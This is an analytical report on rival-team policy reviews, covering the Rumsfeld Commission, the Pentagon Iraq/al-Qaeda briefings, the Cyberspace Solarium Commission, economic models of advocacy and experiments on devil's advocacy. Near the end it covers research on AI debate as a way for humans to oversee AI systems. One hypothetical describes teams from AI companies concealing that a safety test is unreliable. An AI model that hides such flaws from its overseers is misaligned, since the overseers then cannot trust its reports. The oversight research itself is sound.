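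Any two members could have added a dissenting footnote, but none did. Garwin stressed that they had not predicted that any of these countries would build such a missile, which helps to explain why supporters and opponents of missile defence could agree. Both could sign a statement about what a determined government could do because it committed them to very little about what any government was likely to do.

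Much of the public read it as a forecast anyway. The columnist William Safire concluded that the country no longer had several years in which to build a defence. The commissioners had encouraged this reading by adding that North Korea and Iran both gave high priority to threatening American territory and were already pursuing the missiles to do it. Greg Thielmann complained five years later, in *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, that this made it sound as though the five years had already begun. He had recently retired from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had resisted the commission's view, so he was not a neutral critic.

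On 31 August, less than seven weeks after the report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1. American intelligence had expected two stages. The third, meant to put a small satellite into orbit, failed. The launch was good evidence that North Korea had worked on staging, a necessary step towards longer range, without the agencies noticing. It was much weaker evidence that a nuclear missile was close, because the rocket could not have carried anything as heavy as a nuclear warhead to the United States and North Korea had not shown that a warhead would survive re-entry. But the launch made the commission's findings very hard to challenge in Washington.

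### How the missile forecasts turned out

According to Thielmann, by the summer of 2003 none of the newer missile states had tested a missile with even half of intercontinental range. North Korea first flew the larger Taepo Dong-2 in July 2006, and the missile failed within a minute. The country's first successful test of an intercontinental missile came in July 2017, 19 years after the report, and by the end of that year it had flown one with an estimated range long enough to reach all of the continental United States. It did this with very few flights of each design, so the commission was right that such a country could skip much of the testing that Americans considered necessary.

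Iran flew its medium-range Shahab-3 a week after the report, as the commission had said it might. It put a satellite into orbit in 2009 but had not tested an intercontinental missile by the end of 2024. In its ten-year figure for Iraq, the commission assumed that the United Nations would lift its controls. The controls stayed in place until the American-led invasion of 2003, when Iraq had nothing close to an intercontinental missile.

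The five years run from a decision, and nobody outside Tehran knows whether Iran ever made one, so Iran's record can hardly count against the commission whatever happens. North Korea is a fairer test because it was launching three-stage rockets in 1998 and had presumably decided already. It needed about twelve years, even leaving out the seven from 1999 to 2006 when it stopped testing long-range missiles.

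The 1995 estimate that Congress had found unsatisfactory did better. The 15 years it covered ended in 2010 without any new country having a missile that could threaten the 48 states. The State Department's analysts also did well. In February 2001 they told the Senate that only North Korea could threaten the American homeland with missiles in that decade, and only if it began testing again. Their predecessors' forecast in 1976 had also been more accurate than Team B's. Two cases don't prove much, but in both the government already had the better forecast, recorded as a minority view.

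The other agencies moved towards the commission's view. In their 1999 estimate, they counted a missile as a threat from its first flight test, whereas previously they had waited until a military could use it. They also emphasised what "could" happen over what was likely. Thielmann thinks this made their work less useful to policymakers. He also blames the commission for helping to end the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement that limited missile defences. President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. He had other reasons for doing so, and the commission had given no advice on defences, but its report gave supporters of withdrawal the evidence they most often needed.

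### The Iraq and al-Qaeda briefings, 2002

Rumsfeld became defence secretary again in 2001, with Wolfowitz as his deputy. In July 2002 Wolfowitz told his special assistant and two members of the Pentagon's policy office to critically review intelligence on contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda. *Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, gives the Pentagon's side of what followed. The three wrote a draft briefing on how the contacts might look without the assumption that Saddam Hussein's secular party and Islamic extremists would never cooperate.

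The question was reasonable, because analysts who start from that assumption will discount reports of cooperation, perhaps wrongly. But the authors all worked under Wolfowitz or Douglas Feith, who ran the policy office, and nobody had the job of defending the agencies' view. The authors found cooperation "in all categories" and a "mature, symbiotic" relationship. They also listed as a "known contact" an April 2001 meeting in Prague between Mohammed Atta, the lead hijacker of the September 11 attacks, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The agencies doubted that the meeting had taken place.

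Rumsfeld heard the briefing and had the briefers give it to George Tenet, the CIA director. In September, without Tenet's knowledge, they gave another version to the deputy national security adviser and the vice president's chief of staff. They had added a slide that alleged "fundamental problems" with the way the agencies assessed the evidence, and wrongly suggested that the agencies wanted proof fit for a court. The agencies had no chance to comment on it.

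Thomas Gimble, the Defense Department's acting inspector general, interviewed 72 people and presented his findings in February 2007. The transcript is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008). Gimble found that the work was lawful and authorised by the department's leaders, but he called it "inappropriate" because it did not clearly show where it departed from the agencies' consensus and was in some cases presented as intelligence. When Senator Carl Levin, the committee's Democratic chairman, asked whether the underlying intelligence supported the analysis, Gimble said it partially did.

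The policy office rejected nearly all of this. It argued that policy staff routinely criticise intelligence, that every version was marked as a draft, and that such senior listeners could see that it differed from the agencies' work. It pointed out that Tenet had told Congress of "solid reporting of senior level contacts" going back a decade. Senator James Inhofe, a Republican, reminded the hearing that the Senate Intelligence Committee had unanimously found that policymakers' questions had improved the CIA's work. Some analysts had gone back to their files and found information they had missed.

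Tenet's statements show that the authors did not invent the contacts. But two organisations can meet for ten years without having a mature, symbiotic relationship. Both the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency disavowed that description, according to a declassified passage of the inspector general's report that the Office of Senator Carl Levin (2007) released. The agencies never found an operational relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Inhofe's point is a good defence of asking analysts hard questions, but the authors could have done that without giving the White House a separate briefing.

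The inspector general's draft had recommended that when the policy office disagreed with the agencies, it should state their consensus and explain why it disagreed. The office replied that this would constrain and burden policy work. That may be true for routine papers, but the burden seems light for a briefing whose whole purpose was to present such a disagreement.

### Can a rival team defeat debate?

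Mitchell uses the Iraq case to argue that a competitive exercise can destroy the debate it is supposed to provide. People trust a claim more if it has withstood criticism from informed opponents. Officials who want a particular conclusion can therefore appoint a rival team, skip the criticism, and still present the result as a serious second opinion. A confident but untested claim then replaces a more cautious one that many analysts have checked. Mitchell calls this a "Team B intelligence coup" and counts the 1976 panel and the 1998 commission among the forerunners of the Iraq case.

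The Iraq briefings fit this description closely. The policy office stresses that Tenet heard them, and he could have objected more strongly than he seems to have. But the agencies had never seen one of the slides, so they could not answer it, and the agency papers that White House officials had could not contain a reply either. Having one CIA analyst in the room would have changed the exercise a great deal and taken almost no effort.

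The Rumsfeld Commission fits less well. The agencies knew about it, briefed it and read its conclusions along with everyone else, so there was nothing like a briefing held without the CIA's knowledge. Its members had opposing views on missile defence, and Garwin was free to argue in public that the report did not justify building one. Mitchell has a stronger case about what the commission left out. It assigned no one to challenge the five-year figure before publication. A second team might have asked why the engineers' estimates allowed so little for the setbacks that even advanced countries had suffered. After publication, its members' unanimity and the North Korean launch made the figure harder to question. The commission therefore weakened debate, but more because of its design and luck than because of concealment.

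Choosing members who disagree about policy is also a weaker safeguard than the Senate committee's criticism of Team B might suggest. These members may still share the same mistaken estimate, or may agree on wording that none of them has reason to contest.

### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2019–2020

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the defence authorisation act for 2019, and asked it what strategy would protect the United States from serious cyberattacks and what laws and policies that strategy would need. Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher chaired it, and the commissioners included serving officials such as FBI director Christopher Wray. Gallagher admired Eisenhower's Solarium project and had written about it.

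The final report of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) describes a procedure that followed the original quite closely, with three task forces each taking one approach. The first wanted to actively disrupt attackers and penalise them. The second relied on denial, making networks so hard to attack that adversaries gain little from trying. The third wanted international norms that would draw states into responsible behaviour. These approaches roughly matched the positions in the public debate. The most aggressive of those positions was "persistent engagement", US Cyber Command's doctrine of staying in constant contact with adversaries and countering their operations before they reach American networks.

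Over five months the task forces worked separately, held more than 300 meetings and wrote independent reports, each with its own account of the main problem. Outside red teams criticised the drafts. On 25 October 2019 the commission held a stress test for the task forces at Fort McNair in Washington, where the 1953 teams had also worked. The organisers gave them scenarios in which attackers struck a hypothetical country's political institutions, armed forces, banks and infrastructure, and commissioners and red-team members questioned each task force on how well its strategy would work. This was an improvement on 1953, when nobody tested the strategies against the same crisis.

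The commissioners then gave formal comments on each strategy, and the staff tabulated them. The result, in March 2020, was "layered cyber deterrence", which had one layer for each task force's approach: shaping behaviour through norms, denying benefits and imposing costs. It came with more than 75 recommendations, including a national cyber director in the White House and new committees in Congress.

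### Merging the strategies instead of choosing

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who had advised the commission, made the main criticism within days. In *Did the Cyberspace Solarium Commission Live Up to its Name?*, Rovner (2020) called the report a consensus product and a "laundry list", and found it "unclear what, if anything, it rejects". The advocates of persistent engagement had developed it because they thought deterrence did not work against everyday hacking, and they explicitly rejected deterrence. The commission endorsed their operations but classified them as deterrence. Eisenhower's teams also had to estimate the cost of their plans, whereas the new commission wanted to spend more and do more.

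The commission held its contest between rival teams in October, and the event seems to have been demanding, but the commissioners then declined to pick a winner. Rovner mistakenly thought the commission had abandoned the contest.

In their report, they argued for combining the layers. They wrote that narrow definitions of deterrence miss how far technology has changed, and that the government should use its different tools at the same time because adversaries range from thieves to armies. They did rank the layers to some extent, giving priority to denial. They also had a practical reason for combining them. Earlier commissions had produced "overwhelming expert consensus but limited policy action", and this one wanted proposals that Congress could pass without delay. King and Gallagher wrote that every commissioner had been willing to compromise because all of them thought the existing policy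 was failing. *Building a National Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano and Jensen 2021), by two of the commission's staff and advisers, also treats the plan for getting laws passed as part of the work.

This is a better defence than Rovner allows. Eisenhower could order his officials to carry out a strategy, but the commissioners had to persuade Congress to vote for each proposal, and a list that offers something to every camp is easier to pass piece by piece.

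The record of action gives this defence some support. The most recent count is in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025), written for the project that carries on the commission's work. The share of the original 82 recommendations that the government had fully carried out rose from 22% in 2021 to 48% in 2024, then fell to 35% in October 2025, with another 34% close to completion. Nearly a quarter of the completed recommendations lost that status in a single year. Congress created the cyber director's office within a year of the commission's report, and the Senate confirmed its third director in August 2025. That same month, the administration announced that it was closing the centre for combining cyber threat intelligence, which the commission had wanted to strengthen.

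Mark Montgomery was the commission's executive director, so the commission's own people are assessing its record, although they reported the decline plainly. A more serious limitation is that their assessments count laws, orders and other official actions. A government could carry out half the list without having a coherent strategy, or carry out all of it and still suffer the attacks it was meant to prevent. Ma and Montgomery note that attacks continue and that adversaries evidently don't face serious enough consequences for them.

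Combining strategies does no harm when they apply to different situations and there is enough money for all of them. Rovner accepts that threats of retaliation can protect critical infrastructure, where an attack would be destructive enough to make the threat believable, and doubts only that they deter spying, theft and propaganda. A plan that used deterrence to protect infrastructure and persistent engagement against spying, theft and propaganda would still make a definite choice, because it would tell officials where not to rely on deterrence. The commission put both strategies into its cost-imposing layer.

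Combining strategies is difficult when they compete for the same money, undermine each other or depend on contradictory beliefs. Operating inside other countries' networks, for example, may make it harder to persuade those countries to accept limits on such operations. Whether threats reduce everyday hacking is an estimate question, and two contradictory answers to it cannot both be true. Including both in the same document lets the judge avoid deciding between them and leaves officials to decide separately as they spend their budgets. The commissioners acknowledged one such case, writing that the best they could manage on whether to protect strong encryption or guarantee the police access to devices was a common statement of principles.

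Eisenhower's final policy was also a combination, but the advocates of rollback could tell from it that they had lost. Before signing any merged strategy, a sponsor can check for the same clarity by asking each team which of its main proposals the text rules out. If every team answers "none", the sponsor has probably postponed the decision.

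## Why opposed advocates can inform a decision, with a worked calculation

A decision maker may learn more from two opposed advocates than from one neutral investigator, even though each advocate picks out the evidence that suits one side. Economists have studied this since the 1980s, mostly with courts, lobbyists and sellers in mind. Their models are much simpler than any real review, but they make clear what the method depends on.

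### Rivals with facts the judge can check

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. The parties in their model already know the facts. They can hide facts but not invent them, because the judge can check whatever they present.

A shrewd judge may not need competition. Suppose the judge knows that a company has tested its product. If the company shows no results, the judge can assume the worst, so a company with excellent results will show them. Silence then suggests that the results were less than excellent, so a company with good results will show them too. The same reasoning applies all the way down to the company with the worst results, which has nothing to gain by showing them. But this works only if the judge knows what the company could have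 shown and what it wants.

A judge who learns a fact only when somebody presents it can rely on the parties' rivalry instead. If two teams want opposite decisions, any fact that bears on the choice helps one of them, and that team will present it. The judge doesn't have to work out what anyone's silence means. The precise condition is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want the judge to know it (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011, *Competition in Persuasion*).

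Giving every team the same files, as Eisenhower's organisers did, helps to meet the assumption that the parties know the facts. If one team leaves out a report that weakens its case, its rivals have the report and a reason to mention it.

### Evidence that somebody has to find

Often nobody has the evidence a decision needs, and getting it takes a lot of work. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines how a decision maker could get people to do that work. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises and extends the model. The decision maker can adopt policy A, adopt policy B or keep the status quo. If good evidence turns up for only one policy, that policy is the right choice. If it turns up for both or for neither, the status quo is best. The decision maker can't see how hard anyone searches, and a contract can't easily reward good evidence because evidence is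 harder to verify than a decision. The reward therefore has to depend on the decision.

Suppose each search for evidence on a policy has a 50% chance of finding some. A lone investigator who earns a bonus for any change from the status quo has a 50% chance of getting it after investigating one policy. Investigating both leaves the chance at 50%, because half the time the two searches find evidence that cancels out or find nothing, so the investigator has no reason to do the second search. A bonus for keeping the status quo is no better, since the investigator can earn it by doing nothing.

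Now suppose there are two advocates. One earns a bonus only if the decision maker adopts A, and the other only if the decision maker adopts B. A's advocate has no chance of the bonus without searching. Searching gives a 25% chance, the probability that A's advocate finds something and B's advocate doesn't. A bonus of four times the cost of a search is just enough to make both advocates search, and on average the decision maker pays only what the searches cost.

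The bonus doesn't have to be money. Tirole (1993) argues in *The Internal Organization of Government* that officials have weak financial incentives and work largely for their careers, which they build around some mission. Officials may not benefit personally from a mission that balances several public goals, which is one reason to give each ministry its own cause. In 1953 Kennan had reason to work hard on the case for containment because it was his idea.

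Beniers and colleagues divide the search into two periods and find that if A's advocate turns up strong evidence early, B's advocate has no reason to continue, because B can no longer win. The decision maker must therefore also reward B's advocate for blocking A, and that reward sometimes goes to an advocate who has done no work. The decision maker pays less in rewards if one advocate searches first and the other responds, as when spending ministries propose budgets and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. But this takes longer or leaves less time for each search. In a competing-team review, a team that hears halfway through that its rival has an excellent case may likewise stop trying, which is one argument for keeping the teams apart.

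Economists disagree about how advocates compare with a neutral investigator who works hard. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that an arbitrator does better by hearing two opposed parties, even if the arbitrator could have been equally well informed without them. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, because when neither side proves its case, the arbitrator can rule against the side that would have found proof more easily if it had been right. But Gentzkow and Kamenica note that Shin's advocates get two independent looks at the facts while the neutral investigator gets one, which may account for some of the difference.

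Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither opposed advocates nor a neutral investigator is always better. Advocates start with more information, but the judge compares the most favourable evidence from each side, whereas a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. The average is a better guide if the most striking results are often flukes.

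### Where the argument breaks down

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites some work in which competition increases disclosure and other work in which it reduces disclosure. The effect depends largely on whether the judge can check the evidence, what the teams gain by withholding evidence, and how evenly matched they are.

When nobody can check a claim, the team that makes it can exaggerate. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study an intermediate case, in which sources can misrepresent the facts but larger lies harm them more, for instance by damaging their reputation. Adding a source with the opposite bias restrains the original source but introduces new distortions. The judge gains if lying harms the new source enough. Both sources mislead only when the case for either decision is fairly close, which is when the judge most needs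 help. A very sceptical judge can do better with a single source. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, reach a similar result for a leader who has one loyal adviser and one who is better informed but biased. The leader may do best to drop the loyal adviser, because consulting both can make the better-informed one less truthful.

A fact may go unmentioned if no team gains from revealing it. For example, three teams recruited from AI companies might all prefer not to mention that a safety test all their plans depend on is unreliable. The same can happen with independent members if the list of strategies leaves one out, as when no Solarium team argued for détente.

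Rivals can also stay silent when they have no shared interest in silence. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies whose drugs each have a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that will probably work for them. If neither company reveals how well its drug works, each sells to 25% of patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20%, while its rival sells to 40%, so both stay silent and patients learn nothing. If each company could test the other's drug, patients could learn how well both drugs work. Teams that can examine only their own strategies are in a similar position to the two companies.

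Whether adding an opponent helps the judge also depends on whether disclosing or concealing evidence is costly. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) considers parties who each hold different evidence. If disclosure is costly, a party that expects its opponent's evidence to move the judge towards the truth anyway has less reason to disclose its own, so adding an opponent can leave the judge worse informed. If concealment is costly, because auditors or whistleblowers may expose it, adding an opponent makes each party disclose more, and the judge always benefits.

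Large differences in skill can mislead a judge even if everyone is honest. Suppose good evidence exists for both strategies, and the strong team has a 90% chance of finding the evidence for its strategy while the weak team has a 30% chance. The judge will see only the strong team's evidence 63% of the time, and may take the weak team's silence to mean that there was nothing to find. The gap also tends to grow. In the working-paper version, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), Shin found that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more to it than the last. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that differences in the parties' wealth can produce large inequalities in criminal trials. A sponsor can give all the teams the same budget, but equalizing their talent is harder.

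### What a review is worth

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the decision-maker has a report beforehand. It equals the expected value of the best choice with the report minus the expected value of the best choice without it.

In this invented example, a government must either halt the development of more advanced AI or let it continue at a controlled pace. The better choice depends on whether alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, is hard. The government thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard. On the government's scale, a halt is worth 70 if alignment is hard and 50 if it is not. Continuing is worth 20 if alignment is hard and 80 if it is not.

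Without a review, halting has an expected value of 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58, and continuing has an expected value of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 56. The government should therefore halt, but the difference is only 2. It should continue if it comes to think that the chance of alignment being hard is below 37.5%.

Now suppose a review gives the right answer 75% of the time, whichever answer is right. If the reviewers report "hard", the government should raise its estimate from 40% to about 67% and halt. If they report "not hard", it should lower its estimate to about 18% and continue.

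| Truth | Report | Chance | Choice | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | "Hard" | 30% | Halt | 70 |
| Hard | "Not hard" | 10% | Continue | 20 |
| Not hard | "Hard" | 15% | Halt | 50 |
| Not hard | "Not hard" | 45% | Continue | 80 |

Multiplying each chance by its worth and adding the results gives 66.5, so the review is worth 8.5. A perfect review would be worth 18.

This figure compares the competing teams with no review, so it overstates their advantage over an ordinary review. If an ordinary committee would have been right 65% of the time, it would have raised the expected value to 62.7, and the teams would add only 3.8 more. The theory of advocacy gives reasons to expect some improvement in accuracy, but no way to calculate these percentages.

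Even an honest review may have no value, because the sponsor might make the same decision whatever the reviewers report. If the government had started out 70% sure that alignment was hard, a report of "not hard" from the same reviewers would lower its estimate only to about 44%, and it would still halt. A sponsor who strongly favours one option, as Eisenhower probably did, needs a more accurate review than an undecided sponsor does.

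### Predetermined reviews

A review is formally predetermined if the probability of each possible report is the same whatever the facts are. Suppose a panel reports "not hard" 90% of the time when alignment is hard, and also 90% of the time when it isn't. Its report might vary with which member drafts the summary, but it doesn't vary with whether alignment is hard. Hearing "not hard" from this panel should therefore leave the government's estimate at 40%. A government that understands this will ignore the panel, halt, and get 58, so the review has no value.

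A government that trusts the panel as if it were right 75% of the time will do worse. It will continue 90% of the time and halt 10% of the time, for an expected value of 0.9 × 56 + 0.1 × 58 = 56.2. It will also be overconfident after hearing "not hard", because it will think that continuing is worth about 69 when it is worth 56.

The loss of 1.8 is small because the two choices were close in value. If continuing when alignment is hard were worth −50 instead of 20, the expected value for a government that trusted the panel would fall from 58 to 31.

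A panel fixed to report "hard" is equally uninformative. It would do no visible damage in this example, because a government that trusted the panel would halt, as it would have done anyway. But the government would still miss the 8.5 that a real review would have added, and might believe that experts had confirmed its decision.

A biased review can still be useful. Suppose another panel leans heavily towards "not hard", reporting "hard" only 40% of the time when that is true and 10% of the time when it is false. This review raises the expected value to 62.2, a gain of 4.2. If the panel does report "hard", the government should raise its estimated probability of "hard" to about 73%, higher than after the same report from the even-handed reviewers. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies this idea to foreign policy, building on a 1985 model by Calvert. An unexpected warning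 from an adviser who normally favours a policy can alert a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's warning cannot.

### Would the report have differed?

A sponsor could have tested Team B's one-sided panel by asking whether its report would have differed if the facts had differed, and the calculation gives that test a firmer basis. With several teams, the sponsor should apply the test to their combined output, not to each team's recommendation. Eisenhower's rollback team had to argue for rollback whatever it found, so he learned nothing from its doing so. But he could learn a lot from the cost of its best plan and the risk of war it carried, because those would have looked different if rollback had been easier.

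The test is much less useful for values. Suppose two ministers agree that alignment has a 35% chance of being hard, but one values continuing in that case at 20 and the other at 0. The first will want to continue, while the second will want to halt, because 35% is above their 30% threshold for halting. No discovery about alignment would show that either had chosen the wrong number. A team that gave catastrophe the same weight whatever the evidence would fail the test without having done anything wrong.

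Tirole gives the more ordinary example of the American environmental agency, which must cut pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Even if it could measure both, it would still have to decide what cost was reasonable. The choice of judge therefore matters as well as the quality of the report. Sanesi and Vaccari show that better information can help the judge but reduce total welfare, because the judge uses it to pursue their own goals. An AI company that ran an excellent review might make a choice that was better for its shareholders but worse for the public.

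Some disagreements about values are partly about facts. For instance, the 70 that the government assigns to a halt probably depends on whether other countries would stop too. Rival teams could look for evidence on that, and it would pass the test, but they could not discover how much the government should be willing to give up for a lower risk of catastrophe.

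## Experiments on assigned advocacy and dissent

The economists' models assume that advocates can argue a case without coming to believe it, and that judges draw sensible conclusions from what they hear. Experiments have tested both assumptions, though on a much smaller scale than a real competing-team review. Most were short, and many participants were students.

### Conflict and consensus in groups

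The closest laboratory equivalent to a competing-team review is dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan and a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. Early studies comparing it with devil's advocacy gave conflicting results. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, suspected that the laboratory tasks were partly responsible.

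David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published a more realistic comparison in 1986. Students in groups of four analysed a business case. In the dialectical inquiry groups, one pair wrote a plan and its assumptions, the other pair built a counter-plan on opposite assumptions, and all four debated until they agreed. In the devil's advocacy groups, the second pair only criticised the first pair's work. The consensus groups talked until they agreed. Judges rated the assumptions and plans from the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups above those from the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy.

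But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more eager to keep working together and more willing to accept the group's decision. These differences would matter more in a government, because officials who lose an argument often have to carry out the decision.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found that dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy also beat consensus among fast-rising middle managers. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer.

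*The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game, using sixteen groups of students and eight of managers. Participants were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus, and found the debates exhilarating. The groups that used dialectical inquiry also invested more in factories and research, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of long-term planning. But investing more isn't always wise, and the study had only two groups of managers for each method.

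Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the earlier experiments, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not (reported in De Dreu and Weingart 2003). The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less consistent. Developing a full counter-plan is much of the extra work in a competing-team review, and it has not clearly improved judgements in laboratory experiments. The business cases in these experiments may be too small to show a benefit, since a good critic can often see the alternative without working out its costs.

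De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams that disagreed more about their tasks tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. This doesn't show that the disagreement caused these problems, because failing teams may have more to argue about. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment with teams whose members each held a clue that the others lacked, found that teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions but also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

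### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that asking people to pretend to disagree would bring the benefits of real disagreement. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) gives a first-person account of two experiments on this. In the earlier one, groups of four decided how much to award the victim in a personal injury case. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, which let the experimenters script every message each participant read from the others.

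Every participant began by favouring a low award. Some then read messages from a member who argued for a high one, either sincerely or because they had been asked to play devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly produced more reasons for their original view.

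In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants either did not know what the advocate really thought, knew that she disagreed with her own arguments, or knew that she agreed with them. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice typed the dissenter's comments from a script. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than groups with any of the devil's advocates. It made no difference whether the advocate believed what she was arguing.

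This suggests that in a competing-team review, even someone who believes in a position loses some influence once the sponsor has assigned it. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat role-players differently because nobody can persuade them to change position. Assigning positions protects officials who defend an unpopular strategy, but it may also make their arguments easier to dismiss.

The result may not fully apply to competing-team reviews, though. Nemeth and colleagues counted and rated solutions, but did not test whether groups chose the right one. Their dissenter also had to follow a script, whereas a real team can find new evidence and change its plan when someone exposes a weakness. Finally, their participants were defending their own views, as a sponsor with a strong favourite would, but an undecided judge would not.

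Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. It found that having members who preferred different options countered this tendency more effectively than appointing a devil's advocate.

In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. They divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started with a disagreement did better, even when no member had initially preferred the best candidate. A sponsor might therefore benefit from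 real disagreement between teams whose strategies are all mistaken, as long as someone can combine what the teams know.

An assigned critic may still help when group members already genuinely disagree. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two options over several rounds, and measured how much they increased their commitment to an earlier choice. This escalation fell in groups that had both differing preferences and a member playing devil's advocate.

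### What a role does to the advocate

Advocates may also come to believe their own case. The best-known test is *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony, adapted from a real collision case in Texas. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Each privately predicted what a real judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and said what a fair settlement would be. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and paid legal fees for every five minutes they took.

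The experimenters varied only when participants learned their roles. When participants learned their roles before reading the testimony, the motorcyclists' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading the testimony and making their predictions, the gap was about $7,000, and only 6% of pairs failed to settle. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, gives the hypothesis behind the design, which is that people can more easily read evidence in a biased way than change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

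Warning people about the bias did not help. Participants who were warned expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune themselves. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own side worked much better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same case to 98 business students and asked half of them to do this. The gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 among those students and $21,783 among the rest. Only 4% of the pairs who listed weaknesses failed to settle, compared with 35% of the other pairs.

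The bias also appears in law students, even though their training teaches them to see both sides. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument of an insider trading case, then predicted how the real court would rule. About 50% of the students who had represented the government expected it to win, compared with 20% of those who had represented the defendant and 40% of those who had played the judge. In most of the classes, the students had learned their roles less than an hour earlier.

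Spamann also reminded some of the students to answer now as neutral observers. This had no detectable effect, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. He also points out that a gap of 30 percentage points is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased, so a role may strongly affect some people and not affect most.

Competitive debaters are a tougher test because they are used to defending positions they did not choose. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 of them at four international competitions, covering 19 motions on topics such as migration and the regulation of technology companies. Debaters were randomly assigned a side and had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they judged whether certain factual statements were true and estimated how likely their side was to win the same debate in other rooms. They also divided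 money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

The debaters had already moved towards their assigned side. They were more likely to believe factual claims that favoured it and more confident that it had the stronger case, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on each measure. The effect on their donations was weak. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that the average effect was about 21% as large as in earlier laboratory studies, so those studies may overstate it.

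An hour of debate did not noticeably reduce the bias, even though debaters could afterwards list more arguments for the other side. A tenfold increase in the prize for accurate answers did not clearly reduce it either. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts, but just as overconfident in their side's case.

### What opposed advocates do for a judge

AI researchers have run many of the recent experiments on how debate affects a judge who knows less than the debaters. They hope people could use debates to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check on their own. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that people answering hard reading questions under time pressure did no better when they also saw an argument for each of two possible answers.

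*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported better results with a longer format. Two language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but could see which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with no help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. These models were much less capable than those of 2026, but the experiment remains one of the clearest successes for opposed advocates.

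Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a narrower benefit when they tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic as well as reading, with weaker models as judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, it clearly helped only on the reading questions, where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Results were mixed on the other tasks, where the judge already had all the information.

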